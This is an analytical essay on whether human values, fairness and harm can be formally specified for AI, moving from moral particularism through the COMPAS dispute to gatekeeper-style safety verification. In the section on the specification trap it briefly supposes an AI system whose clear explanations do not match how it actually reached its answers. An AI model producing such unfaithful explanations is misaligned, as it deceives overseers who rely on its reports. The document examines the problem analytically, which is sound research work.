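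On the opposing view, a thick concept consists of a description, which picks out the acts, and a separate attitude towards them. Croom's *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein’s Rule-Following Considerations* explains that a person could then master the descriptive part independently of the evaluation. In 1981 John McDowell argued against this by imagining an outsider who tries to learn a community's moral word from examples, with no idea why its members care about it. He saw no reason to think the outsider could always predict how the members would apply the word to a new case, since the cases might belong together only in light of what the members care about. A programmer who wants a value-free description of cruelty needs one that would let such an outsider predict how people apply the word.

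### McDowell's argument

McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, had already argued that no set of rules captures what a good person knows. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. A kind person reliably notices when a situation calls for kindness and acts for that reason. This sensitivity is a form of knowledge.
2. The knowledge is not only about feelings. Sometimes an act will upset one person, but another person has a right to it, and a kind person can tell when the right matters more. Kindness therefore can't be separated from fairness or the other virtues, and what a kind person knows is how to live in general.
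3. If someone could codify this knowledge, each correct judgement would follow by deduction from a general principle and the facts of the case.
4. However carefully someone draws up the rules, there will be cases in which applying them mechanically seems wrong, even to an author who hasn't changed their mind.
5. One might insist that a principle must exist anyway, or the person's judgements would not be consistent. McDowell calls this a prejudice. Even people who continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 by a stated rule rely on a shared sense of what counts as doing the same thing again.
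6. Judgement can therefore be consistent without a principle behind it, and there is no reason to explain away the experience in step 4. Moral knowledge is not codifiable.

The argument depends mainly on step 4. McDowell supports that step with Aristotle's view that generalisations about conduct hold only for the most part, and with an appeal to how things look to "an unprejudiced eye". The point about number series removes a reason for rejecting step 4 but can't support it, because "add 2" is a rule anyone can write down. Someone who suspects that a longer code would do better can accept everything McDowell writes about numbers and remain unconvinced.

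The argument accounts well for hard cases. Suppose two people disagree about whether a remark was cruel, and one of them runs out of arguments and says, "But don't you see?" This person can still help the other see the remark differently by redescribing it or explaining what the concept of cruelty is for, and these are real reasons even though they aren't proofs. McDowell rejects both the view that the person could in principle state a formula that proves the point and the view that there is no right answer and the two are only deciding what to say.

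Particularists, most prominently Jonathan Dancy, add that a feature that supports a conclusion in one case can count against it in another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* calls this the holism of reasons. If something looks red, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But for someone who has taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, it is a reason to believe the thing is blue. Similarly, breaking the law usually counts against an act, but it can count in favour of one that protests against an unjust law.

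If reasons are holistic, a rubric with fixed weights has the wrong form for moral judgement, since each criterion earns the same points in every case. But a code could still work if its rules included their exceptions. A rule can include the exception about the drug, and a rule about obeying the law can include one about protest. To rule out codes altogether, particularists also need McDowell's claim that the list of exceptions never ends.

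### A pattern to learn

In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000) replied with an argument about learning. They begin with a person who judges an act wrong because it broke a promise, then right after learning that it saved a life, then wrong again after learning that many more people died as a result. Each time, descriptive information changed the verdict. Nearly everyone in the debate also accepts that two acts can't differ morally unless they differ in some other way. So there is in principle a complete list of descriptions that fit all the right acts, though it might be endless.

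People learn moral words from a finite number of examples. They then apply the words to new cases, and others understand them and often agree. If right acts had nothing in common except being right, the examples would not help with the next case. Right acts must therefore share a pattern, and people learn that pattern from the examples.

Particularists can accept that there is something to learn but deny that it can be expressed in purely descriptive terms. On McDowell's earlier account of how this could work, children share a human nature and way of life with their teachers, so a few examples, with some talk about why they matter, can change which similarities the children notice. McDowell thought it would be even more remarkable if they could work out a universal formula from so little teaching.

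The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) compares knowing what "cruelty" means for action to knowing the word "and". In many sentences "and" joins two statements, but it doesn't do that in "two and two make four" or "the smoke rose higher and higher". Competent speakers handle all these uses without a core meaning that covers them. The entry adds that particularists and generalists generally agree the endless list is not a moral principle, because it contains irrelevant details and explains nothing. Philosophers also dispute whether shapelessness conflicts with the truism that concepts apply because of how things are, and Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, defends particularism on this point.

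Jackson and colleagues still seem to be right that some pattern guides how a person uses "cruel". A brain is finite, so the pattern has a finite physical basis, and a description of that brain would in principle predict which acts the person would call cruel. But the description might cover billions of connections and would include the person's mistakes, so nobody could read it, teach it or defend it as a principle. McDowell's claim is most convincing when "codify" means writing down something that people can use.

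### Many rules fit the same examples

Examples alone don't determine which pattern a learner should pick up. Ludwig Wittgenstein imagined a pupil who learns to add 2 and does it correctly up to 1000, then continues with 1004 and 1008 and insists that this is the same as before. Everything the pupil wrote earlier fits both the intended rule and the strange one. Formulas can diverge in the same way. For n = 1, 2, 3 and 4,

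2n and 2n + (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)

both give 2, 4, 6 and 8. For n = 5, the first formula gives 10 and the second gives 34.

In 1982 Saul Kripke turned Wittgenstein's remarks on rule-following into a sceptical problem. He imagined someone who has never added numbers as large as 57, and defined "quus" as an operation that gives the ordinary sum if both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. He then asked what makes it true that this person has always meant "plus" and not "quus". Their past answers fit both, and any instructions they gave themselves are in words that could be reinterpreted in the same way. Their tendency to answer in a certain way doesn't settle it either, because people also tend to make mistakes. On Kripke's reading, Wittgenstein concluded that there is no such fact, and that talk of meaning depends on agreement within a community. McDowell denied that Wittgenstein's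 argument was sceptical. In his view, we are right to be confident that a pupil who has learned to add 2 won't write 1004 after 1000, but our confidence comes from sharing a form of life with the pupil, not from knowledge of a hidden mechanism.

Kripke's problem applies equally to "plus" and "cruel", so it can't explain why "cruel" is harder to formalise. For addition, engineers can avoid the practical difficulty by writing the rule as a program. For cruelty, they have to rely mainly on examples. Many rules fit those examples, so the result depends on which one the learner tends to adopt. People who grow up together usually adopt similar rules, but neural networks may not. After training on the same preference data, one of the reward models favoured "Love" and another favoured "Freedom".

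### Recognising a cat without defining one

Networks can learn many concepts that nobody can formally define. The forum post *Are pre-specified utility functions about the real world possible in principle?* points out that no researcher would train a network to recognise cats by starting from a formal definition of "cat" in terms of pixels, because anyone who had such a definition wouldn't need the network. The post argues that even "I have coffee" is impossible to formalise without relying on an ordinary understanding of the words, and therefore questions whether formal results about an AI system's goals will apply to the real world.

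The fact that nobody can define a concept doesn't show that nobody can specify it formally, because a trained network is itself a formal criterion in the same sense as a reward model. A concept is definable if someone can state its conditions in a form that people can read and check. It is learnable if a system can come to apply it correctly to new cases after seeing examples. "Cat" is learnable whether or not it is definable. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's Open Texture* makes a related point against Waismann, who seems to have thought that only definitions can draw boundaries.

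A learner might not need a general rule. Harman's *Moral particularism and transduction* links particularism to a kind of machine learning that goes directly from labelled examples to verdicts on particular new cases.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) applies the distinction to human values in general. A shopper may care about price, safety, beauty and twenty other things but can't score a product on each or say how much each counts. People are also unaware of many of the values they act on, so they can't program those values into a machine, but language models absorb them from human writing. Heylighen goes too far in claiming that nobody could specify a complete utility function (a rule that gives every outcome a number) because no computer could evaluate all the possibilities. The rules of chess specify what counts as winning in a few pages, though no computer can work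 through every possible game.

Training a network on examples does not determine what it will do in unfamiliar cases. People who saw Waismann's gigantic cat would rightly hesitate to say whether it was a cat, because that question has no settled answer yet. A network would still return a score, which may be high even though nothing supports it. Such unsupported scores matter most when developers use the network as a training target.

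How well learning works also depends on why the concept resists definition. Vagueness does little harm, since a network can give borderline cases an intermediate score. With a contested concept, the labels conflict, and someone has to decide whose labels to use. Shapelessness may be less of an obstacle than McDowell's outsider suggests, because language models learn "cruel" from an enormous amount of writing by people who care about cruelty. If a model applies the word to new cases as well as people do, its answers alone don't show whether it has succeeded without sharing that concern or has picked up the concern along with the word, as McDowell would expect.

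### The specification trap

In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) combines three problems to argue that no formal representation of human values can by itself keep an AI system aligned as it becomes more capable and meets new situations. The argument covers learned reward models and written constitutions as well as explicit formulas, so replacing definitions with examples would not avoid it.

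One reason is the is–ought gap, David Hume's observation that facts alone never imply what anyone ought to do. Records of people's choices are facts, and the same choice might express a deep conviction, a whim or a misunderstanding. Spizzirri argues correctly that more records can't close the gap, but people who write a specification can supply the missing premise themselves. For instance, they can decide that doctors' considered judgements should determine what counts as good medical advice. Spizzirri answers that such an assumption only moves the gap. Still, people can debate the assumption, and every law rests on a similar one. Spizzirri would prefer systems to develop values through interaction, as children do. But what children observe of other people also consists of facts, so this proposal has the same gap.

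Another problem is value pluralism, Isaiah Berlin's view that values such as liberty and equality often have no common measure. Suppose a website's owners can't rank policy A, which favours free expression, against policy B, which favours users' safety. They then find a slightly better version of A, A+, and still can't rank it against B. No utility function fits these judgements. If it gives A and B the same number, it has to rank A+ above B, and if it gives them different numbers, it ranks one above the other. These preferences violate completeness, one of the five axioms behind Markov rewards.

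That is a good argument against a single-number reward, but a specification can define which options are acceptable without ranking them. Spizzirri objects that the system still has to choose between A and B when it acts. A human moderator also has to choose, and choosing either of two acceptable policies doesn't violate the specification. If the choice would sacrifice something important, the specification can require the system to ask. Spizzirri is right that asking about every decision would be impractical, but most decisions don't involve such a sacrifice.

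Spizzirri's "extended frame problem" is more troubling. It is a form of open texture in which the AI system itself creates the new cases. For example, suppose developers train a system to be transparent, meaning that it should explain its reasoning clearly. The system later becomes able to write clear, convincing explanations that don't match how it reached its answer. "Transparent" could now mean clear or faithful, and the original criterion doesn't distinguish the two. New ratings won't help much, because raters can't reliably tell which explanations are faithful. People can revise the criterion, but Spizzirri calls this a "moving trap" because the system will keep changing the world. Legislators face a similar problem whenever technology changes, and they usually cope by amending the law, but it is much less certain that they could do so fast enough for advanced AI.

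Spizzirri also argues that the three problems are worse together, because solving any one of them requires solving the others. For example, choosing weights for conflicting values requires a normative premise, and the weights go out of date when the concepts change. This is a good reason not to treat any fixed criterion as complete and final, but it doesn't show that an incomplete criterion must fail if people keep revising it. Spizzirri accepts that current methods have enormous practical value and that the proposed alternative would also need specified training environments and success criteria.

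### Specifications too long to write

El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025), in *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*, suggest that some specifications are too long. They treat a formal specification as a program that checks whether any other program is acceptable, and measure its complexity by the length of the shortest such program. They cite a conjecture that many tasks need more than a million lines, and list translation, drafting emails and recommending content among the tasks that are hard to specify. They also note that the European Union's AI Act is 144 pages long and still far from formal.

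The conjecture is plausible, but nobody could prove it for a task like drafting emails, because a proof would need an exact definition of an acceptable email, which is what we lack in the first place.

A million lines is also less of an obstacle than it used to be, since reward models have billions of weights. A formal criterion of that length can exist and a machine can apply it, but people can't check it. The length of a proof is harmless because the kernel checks the proof against a short statement. Only people can check a long specification against what people want, and Axiom's 5,600 lines of definitions were already hard to check in this way.

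El-Mhamdi and colleagues add that even if someone managed to write a specification, people might not agree on it, as in content moderation. They compare the difficulty to sentencing criminals. Societies have never been able to specify the correct punishment for every crime in advance, so they have worked on specifying how to decide punishments, including who may change the law and by what procedure.

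## What happened when fairness and harm were defined formally?

When deciding a punishment, some American courts use a formula to estimate whether the defendant will offend again. In 2016 a dispute broke out over whether one of these formulas was fair to black defendants. Each side had a precise definition of fairness and was right by its own definition.

### Three kinds of equality

Suppose a tool labels every defendant high-risk or low-risk, and researchers later find out who reoffended. Here are three plausible demands on how it treats two groups:

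- *Equal predictive value.* Of the people with a high-risk label, the same share reoffends in each group.
- *Equal false positive rates.* Of the people who don't reoffend, the same share in each group had a high-risk label.
- *Equal false negative rates.* Of the people who do reoffend, the same share in each group had a low-risk label.

Chouldechova (2017) showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that when two groups have different base rates, meaning different shares of people who reoffend, a tool that makes mistakes can't have the same false positive rate, the same false negative rate, and the same share of correct predictions among the people it labels high-risk for both groups.

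The proof only requires counting. Let p be a group's base rate, PPV the predictive value, and FPR and FNR the false positive and false negative rates. The people who reoffend and have a high-risk label make up a share p(1 − FNR) of the group. Those who have the label but don't reoffend make up (1 − p)FPR. By the definition of predictive value, the ratio of wrong high-risk labels to right ones is (1 − PPV) / PPV, so

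FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR, only p / (1 − p) can differ on the right-hand side. Groups with different base rates must therefore have different false positive rates, unless every high-risk label is correct.

A hypothetical example has 1,000 defendants from each of two towns, Ashby and Barton. The base rate is 50% in Ashby and 20% in Barton, and in both towns the predictive value is 0.7 and the false negative rate is 0.3.

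| | Ashby | Barton |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffend and have a high-risk label | 350 | 140 |
| Don't reoffend but have a high-risk label | 150 | 60 |
| Don't reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 7.5% |

A defendant from Ashby who would not reoffend is four times as likely to be labeled high-risk as one from Barton. Chouldechova describes the possible trade-offs. The court could accept this difference. It could lower Ashby's false positive rate to 7.5% and keep the predictive values equal, but then the tool would miss 82.5% of the people in Ashby who reoffend, up from 30%. Or it could set both error rates at 30% in both towns. Then only 37% of Barton's high-risk defendants would reoffend, compared with 70% of Ashby's, and a judge who knew this would have a reason to treat the same label differently in each town.

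### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS, a risk tool from the company Northpointe, scores defendants from 1 to 10. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016), published by the news organisation ProPublica, compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with whether they reoffended over the next two years. It counted defendants as reoffending if police arrested them again.

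| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive value of a higher-risk label | 63% | 59% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |

ProPublica concluded from the error rates that the tool was biased against black defendants. Northpointe replied that the predictive values were about the same, so a label meant the same thing whatever the defendant's race. ProPublica answered that this might satisfy the judges who use the scores, but that it looks very different to a defendant wrongly classified as a future criminal.

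Chouldechova's identity explains how ProPublica and Northpointe could both be right. In these data the base rate of reoffending was 51% for black defendants and 39% for white. Combined with the predictive values and false negative rates in the table, those base rates give false positive rates of 44% and 23%, which match ProPublica's figures apart from rounding. To equalise the false positive rates while keeping the predictive values equal, the tool would have had to miss about 70% of the black defendants who reoffended, so Northpointe could not have removed the gap with a small improvement to its formula.

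*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a mistake in how ProPublica assembled its data, which raised the overall rate of reoffending from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake also distorted the predictive values but had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so the difference that ProPublica objected to remains.

### The same conflict for scores

One might suspect that the trouble comes from forcing everyone into two categories. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a parallel theorem for tools that give each person a probability. Their conditions are:

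- *Calibration.* Of the people in each group who get a score of 30%, 30% reoffend, and likewise for every other score.
- *Balance for people who reoffend.* Their average score is the same in both groups.
- *Balance for people who don't.* Their average score is the same in both groups.

A tool can meet all of these only if the base rates are equal or its predictions are perfect. To see why, let y be the average score of people who reoffend and x the average score of people who don't. Calibration makes a group's overall average score equal to its base rate p, so

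(1 − p)x + py = p.

Balance requires x and y to be the same in both towns. For Ashby, with p = 50%, the equation simplifies to x = 1 − y. For Barton, with p = 20%, it simplifies to 4x = 1 − y. Both equations can hold only if x = 0 and y = 1, which means everyone who reoffends scores 100% and everyone else scores 0%. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be the same and would have many solutions.

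Requiring only approximate fairness doesn't help much, because a tool can come close to meeting all the conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the groups' base rates are nearly equal. The theorem also applies to probabilities that a person estimates without an algorithm.

These results show the value of formal definition. Each demand sounds reasonable, and before the theorems a legislator could have written all of them into a law without noticing that no tool or judge could obey it. But the mathematics gives no reason to prefer one demand to another, and Kleinberg and colleagues decline to recommend one. The choice depends partly on what happens to people labelled high-risk. If they go to jail, false positives imprison people who would not have reoffended, but if they get a place on a drug programme, false negatives deprive people of help.

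*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) describes the COMPAS dispute as a debate about values that looks like a debate about mathematics. Fairness is a contested concept in Gallie's sense, and the two sides had measured different versions of it. Jacobs and Wallach worry that the technical language hides the choice between these versions from the people it affects most. That is a fair criticism of how researchers conducted the debate, but few people would have known there was a choice without the mathematics.

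A different approach, individual fairness, requires a tool to treat similar people similarly and avoids comparing groups. But someone still has to decide which people are similar. Two defendants with the same record may have grown up in very different circumstances, and whether that makes them dissimilar is much the same question about fairness that the definition was meant to settle.

### Are these measures of fairness at all?

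Some critics of ProPublica argue that unequal error rates do not show bias. An imaginary court that knows each defendant's exact chance of reoffending, either 80% or 20%, illustrates their argument. The court labels everyone with an 80% chance high-risk, regardless of where they live. Half the defendants in Ashby have an 80% chance, but only a tenth of those in Barton do.

This court doesn't seem to treat anyone unfairly. Yet the false positive rate is 20% in Ashby and 2.7% in Barton, because Ashby has more people with a high chance of reoffending, some of whom don't reoffend. To equalise the rates, the court would have to give different labels to people with the same chance. So a gap in error rates can't be unfair in itself.

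I find no flaw in that argument as far as it goes, but a real tool doesn't know anyone's exact chance.

COMPAS learns from records of arrests rather than crimes. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015. If police patrol Ashby more heavily, people there will be arrested more often for the same behaviour. A tool that predicts arrests accurately will then give them higher scores, and it will pass the test of equal predictive value because that test uses the same arrest records.

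Equal predictive value therefore doesn't guarantee fairness either. Jacobs and Wallach add that all these measures compare numbers within a single system, whereas many ideas of fairness concern justice in the wider society, including whether a decision helps to repair past injustice. A gap in any of the measures is best treated as a reason to look for an explanation. Chouldechova tested some possible explanations for a gap in COMPAS. Among defendants who didn't reoffend, the odds of a high-risk label were 2.6 times as high for black defendants as for white ones, and 1.72 times as high after adjusting for age, sex, earlier offences and the seriousness of the charge.

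### Harm as being worse off

Philosophers had struggled to define harm long before AI researchers needed a definition. In 2012 Ben Bradley called the notion "a Frankensteinian jumble" and proposed replacing it with better-behaved ones. But lawmakers can't easily abandon it. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) counted more than 25 references to "harm" or "harmful" in the proposal for the European Union's AI Act.

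The best-known definition of harm is the counterfactual account, under which an act harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. Beckers and colleagues express this by comparing utilities, numbers that represent how good each outcome is for the person. An act that leads to outcome o is harmful if some alternative would have led to an outcome o′ such that u(o) < u(o′).

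In an example of Bradley's, Batman dies of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a flaming cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him anyway, so the heart attack left him no worse off and isn't harm under the counterfactual account. The same problem could arise if a military drone bombed a refugee camp just before rebels would have killed everyone in it. Most people would say the drone harmed the refugees.

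The counterfactual account is too permissive about the drone, but it is also too strict elsewhere, because it counts merely failing to do someone a favour as harm. Suppose Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin is worse off than he would have been with the clubs, so by this definition Batman has harmed Robin.

### A definition with a default

Beckers and colleagues deal with these problems separately. On their definition, an act harms someone if two conditions hold:

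1. The outcome is worse for the person than a default level of welfare.
2. The act, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

The word "caused" has a technical meaning that covers the heart attack. To test whether an act caused an outcome, one imagines a different act while holding some of the other facts as they actually were. One such fact is that the cannonball did not kill Batman, who was already dead. With that fact held fixed, Batman lives if he has no heart attack, so the heart attack caused his death. If the default is being alive, it was also a harm.

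The default explains why Batman does not harm Robin by keeping the golf clubs. Robin had no reason to expect any clubs, so the default is his welfare without them, and he is no worse off than that. If Robin were Batman's caddy and had received new clubs at the start of every season, the default would plausibly include the clubs, and Batman would harm him by keeping them.

Beckers and colleagues make the same point with an example in which Batman doesn't tip a waiter. This harms the waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips and the default includes one, but not in a European country where nobody expects a tip. The causes and utilities can be identical in both countries, so the default alone determines whether Batman harmed the waiter.

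The choice of alternatives can matter just as much. In another example, a self-driving car detects a stationary car ahead that it would hit within 8 seconds. The manufacturer's standard allows the driver, Bob, 10 seconds to take over, so the car steers into the safety fence without alerting him, and he is injured. Bob's utility is 1 if he is not injured, 0.5 if the car hits the fence and 0 if it hits the other car.

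With a default of 1, the car harmed Bob. But the manufacturer gave it only two options, hitting the fence or doing nothing, and doing nothing would have been worse. Beckers and colleagues therefore distinguish harm from strict harm, which also requires that the alternative would not have left the person worse off. With only those two options, the harm was not strict, and the manufacturer can argue that it was justified. Bob wants to include a third option, an alert, and claims that he could then have swerved around the stationary car and escaped uninjured. If that is true, the car strictly harmed him. The definition makes clear what Bob and the manufacturer disagree about, but it doesn't settle the disagreement.

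### Who sets the default?

Beckers and colleagues give no general recipe for choosing a default, and they regard this flexibility as an advantage. For example, people may disagree about whether a doctor harms a patient in great pain by ending the patient's life. The definition can represent this as a disagreement about the default.

This is reasonable for analysing disputes, but applying the definition requires a particular default. Custom supplies one for the waiter, but it is a poor guide where the custom is unjust. If a firm has always paid women less than men, a default based on what women there usually earn would mean that the next woman given a low salary is not harmed. Under a default based on equal pay, she is harmed. Courts and legislatures can set such defaults openly, whereas a company that programs its own default into a product is deciding what it owes the people affected.

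In *Counterfactual harm* (2022), Jonathan Richens and colleagues use a default action instead of a default level of welfare. They compare what someone did with what they would normally be expected to do, such as following clinical guidelines. Beckers and colleagues object that this comparison misses the harm when a doctor follows the guidelines and the patient turns out to have a rare and severe allergy, because the default action and the actual one are the same. Richens and colleagues object in turn to using a default level of welfare, because an act that no one would call a harm can still cause an outcome below that level.

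These choices can change whether an act counts as harm. Suppose Veronica pulls Betty out of a fast river and accidentally breaks her arm. If the only alternative was to let Betty drown, the rescue did not harm her. If Veronica could have saved her without the injury, the rescue counts as harm when the default is a safe rescue, but not when the default is drowning. Both definitions require someone to specify what people are entitled to expect, which is a large part of what defining harm was supposed to settle.

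### Does the measure capture the concept?

A good definition can still fail when someone has to measure the things it mentions. In social science, a construct is an abstract concept that can't be observed directly, such as intelligence or social status. Construct validity concerns whether a measure captures the construct it is named for. Jacobs and Wallach argue that validity is a matter of degree and that researchers have to support claims about it with several kinds of evidence.

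Their examples include a tool that American hospitals used to find the patients who most needed extra care. It predicted each patient's future costs, on the assumption that people who need more care cost more. But black patients had less access to care, so they had cost less than white patients with the same needs. Only 18% of the patients it selected were black, although black Americans have worse health on average. The tool may have predicted costs very well, but the error was in treating cost as a measure of need, just as COMPAS treats arrests as a measure of crime.

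AI benchmark developers face the same problem. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and found that 78.2% of the articles defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, with "harmlessness" as an example. Only 53.4% offered evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

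*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) examined 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% tested only for known risks chosen in advance, and 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates. Only 36 distinguished degrees of harm, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for their scale. A pass rate counts a rude joke and instructions for a weapon as equal failures. It also doesn't account for how often each kind of request occurs. Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of one benchmark's requests about self-harm and 84.8% of its sexual requests, but in real conversations sexual requests were over a hundred times as common as those about self-harm.

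One way to test validity is to check whether measures of the same thing agree. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. Benchmarks for the same safety concept often ranked the models quite differently. Among benchmarks for three concepts that the researchers studied more closely, including refusal, two were more likely to agree if both used a judge model than if both measured the same concept.

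They also found that models' rankings on BBQ-accuracy, a well-known test of bias, resembled their rankings on reasoning tests more than those on other bias tests. A typical question mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that the text doesn't contain enough information to tell. A model might answer "John" because it is sexist or because it reasons badly. This matters because BBQ-accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model.

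In another bias test, models predict from a description whether someone earns more than $50,000, and they score lower if their answers differ between groups. A model whose answers reflect actual inequality more accurately may therefore score worse. Whether that is a fault in the test depends on whether an unbiased answer should reflect existing inequality or ignore it, which was also at issue in the COMPAS dispute.

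Weak agreement doesn't prove that a benchmark is bad, because, as Desai and colleagues point out, a concept such as bias may have several parts that needn't go together. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) raises the prior question of whether there is a single trait for a benchmark to measure. R-Judge, a test of whether models can recognise unsafe behaviour by AI agents, has a plainer flaw. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) reports that answering "unsafe" every time beat five of the models tested, so a good score on R-Judge doesn't require judgement.

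### Where the value choice ends up

Defining fairness and harm formally showed that both require a choice about values. For fairness, the choice is between formulas, and it is hard to overlook because no imperfect tool can satisfy them all when base rates differ. For harm, the choice is which default and which alternatives to put into the formula. This is easier to miss because the formula gives a definite result whatever default someone enters. Yu and colleagues recommend that benchmark developers state whose values their judgements of harm reflect, such as those of experts, regulators or the people affected. The same advice applies to anyone who chooses a default.

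## Can safety be specified and proved for an AI that acts in the world?

A formal definition of harm can become part of a proof about an AI system once someone has chosen its defaults. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out an ambitious plan for such proofs. Its co-authors, including Joseph Halpern, who helped write the causal definition of harm, argue that testing alone can't justify high confidence in a powerful system, because testers may miss a failure. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. Bridge builders had a similar problem in the 1870s, when about a quarter of the bridges they built collapsed within a decade. A better theory of structures later helped cut that rate to under 0.4%.

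### A model, a specification and a verifier

The plan has three components:

- The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect the world.
- The *safety specification* states, in the terms of that model, which effects are acceptable.
- The *verifier* produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the model, or a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

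Suppose an AI system controls the gates of a dam. The water is at 90 metres, and the specification is that it must never rise above 100. According to the world model, the level rises by 0 to 6 metres a day while the gates are closed. If the AI proposes to keep them closed for one day, the water can reach 96 metres at most, so the verifier accepts the plan. If it proposes two days, the water could reach 102 metres, so the verifier rejects it, even though the water hardly ever rises that fast.

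The verifier examines only the proposed plan, so the AI that proposes it can be a neural network that nobody understands, as long as no command reaches the gates without the verifier's approval. Supporters call this arrangement a gatekeeper. In Zave and Jackson's formula, S ∧ W ⊨ R, the world model is W. The safety specification corresponds to R, because it concerns the water rather than the program.

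### Eight levels of specification

Dalrymple and colleagues rank eight ways of specifying safety by how much safety each would provide if it worked. The examples here are additions.

| Level | Specification | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | |
| 1 | Human judges assess safety by their intuitions and preferences | engineers look over the AI's plans |
| 2 | A text in natural language, interpreted by a black-box AI system | a constitution for a chatbot |
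| 3 | Hand-written formal rules for a few properties that are fairly easy to formalise | the water never rises above 100 metres |
| 4 | Logical formulas in which neural networks link human concepts to physical states | "never flood a home", with a network that recognises homes |
| 5 | Formal parts that AI writes and people audit | a long rulebook for the dam, approved clause by clause |
| 6 | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive safety, which take great effort to write | a general definition of harm |
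| 7 | A complete encoding of everything people might want, in every context | none exists |

Human judges are almost at the bottom, presumably because nobody can derive a proof from a judge's intuitions. But a higher level doesn't always cover more kinds of harm. The rule about the water level permits the AI to release polluted water into a town's supply, whereas any engineer reviewing that plan would object. At level 4, the proof is only as reliable as the grounding, because it assumes that the network correctly identifies what counts as a home.

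The plan doesn't depend on reaching level 7. Most specifications are expected to suit one context, such as driving or drug research. The plan also requires that a system be able to satisfy its specification completely, so that it has no reason to keep optimising. An ordinary reward function without an upper limit doesn't meet this requirement.

### How quickly a guarantee weakens

Every such proof depends on the world model, which may be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to allow for this. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a policy that provably meets its specification for n steps in the model will meet it in the real world with a probability of at least

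(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε = 0.0001, the guarantee is 99% over 100 steps and 90% over 1,000, but only about 37% over 10,000. If each step takes a second, 10,000 steps take less than three hours. To keep the guarantee at 99% for that long, ε would have to be about one in a million.

The 37% is a minimum, and the dam might well be safer than that, since most errors in a model don't cause a flood. But the formula tacitly assumes that ε bounds the risk of an error at each step, given that the model has been right so far. If ε bounds only the overall risk at each step, every run of 10,000 steps could contain exactly one error, and the guaranteed minimum would be zero.

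It is also hard to know ε. Engineers can compare the model's past predictions with what happened, but this measures its accuracy only in circumstances that have already occurred. For example, the designers of the warning system at Thule could have measured a tiny error rate on nights when the moon was out of the radar's view. Goodhart's law also applies here, with the world model as the proxy. An AI that searches through thousands of plans for one that passes may find the rare plan that the model wrongly rates as safe.

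One remedy is for the operators to approve the AI for one hour at a time and require a new proof before each hour, with a safe fallback if none arrives. They could also monitor the river and switch to a simpler controller as soon as the river behaves in a way the model excludes.

### Specifying the whole vehicle

A self-driving car needs to recognise other cars, but a car is so hard to define in terms of pixels that there is no formal criterion its vision system could provably meet. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore specify the behaviour of the whole vehicle and leave the vision system without a specification of its own. They adopt this approach from earlier work by one of them, Sanjit Seshia, and his colleagues.

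For instance, a specification might require a vehicle to always stop at least 5 metres short of any stationary object in its lane. Suppose the vehicle travels at 20 metres per second, takes half a second to react and slows by 8 metres per second every second. It covers 10 metres before it starts to brake and 25 while braking, so the vision system has to report the object from at least 40 metres away. This requirement doesn't depend on the type of object, so mistaking a lorry for a bus doesn't violate it. Neither does overlooking a car parked in a side street, because that car isn't in the vehicle's lane.

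The approach replaces a concept that nobody can define with measurable distances and speeds, but some of the difficulty remains. "Object" also needs a definition, because a vehicle that brakes hard for every drifting plastic bag endangers the traffic behind it. And to prove that the vision system detects every object in time, engineers need a model of what the camera might record in rain, at dusk or with a dirty lens.

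Specifying safety for the whole driving system works because a collision is easier to define than a car. For a chatbot, the parts are easier to specify than the whole. Engineers can easily specify a limit on the length of its answers, but they can't formalise the requirement that its advice not harm anyone.

### Has the problem only moved?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, thinks a proof that relies on a world model just moves the problem, because supporters still have to show that the model matches the world (*Formal Verification is Overrated*, 2024). Andrew Dickson makes a similar objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), using the Perseverance mission to Mars as an example. Engineers verified the lander's onboard software, but they had no proof that the lander would reach the surface safely, or even that a faulty transistor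 wouldn't stop the program.

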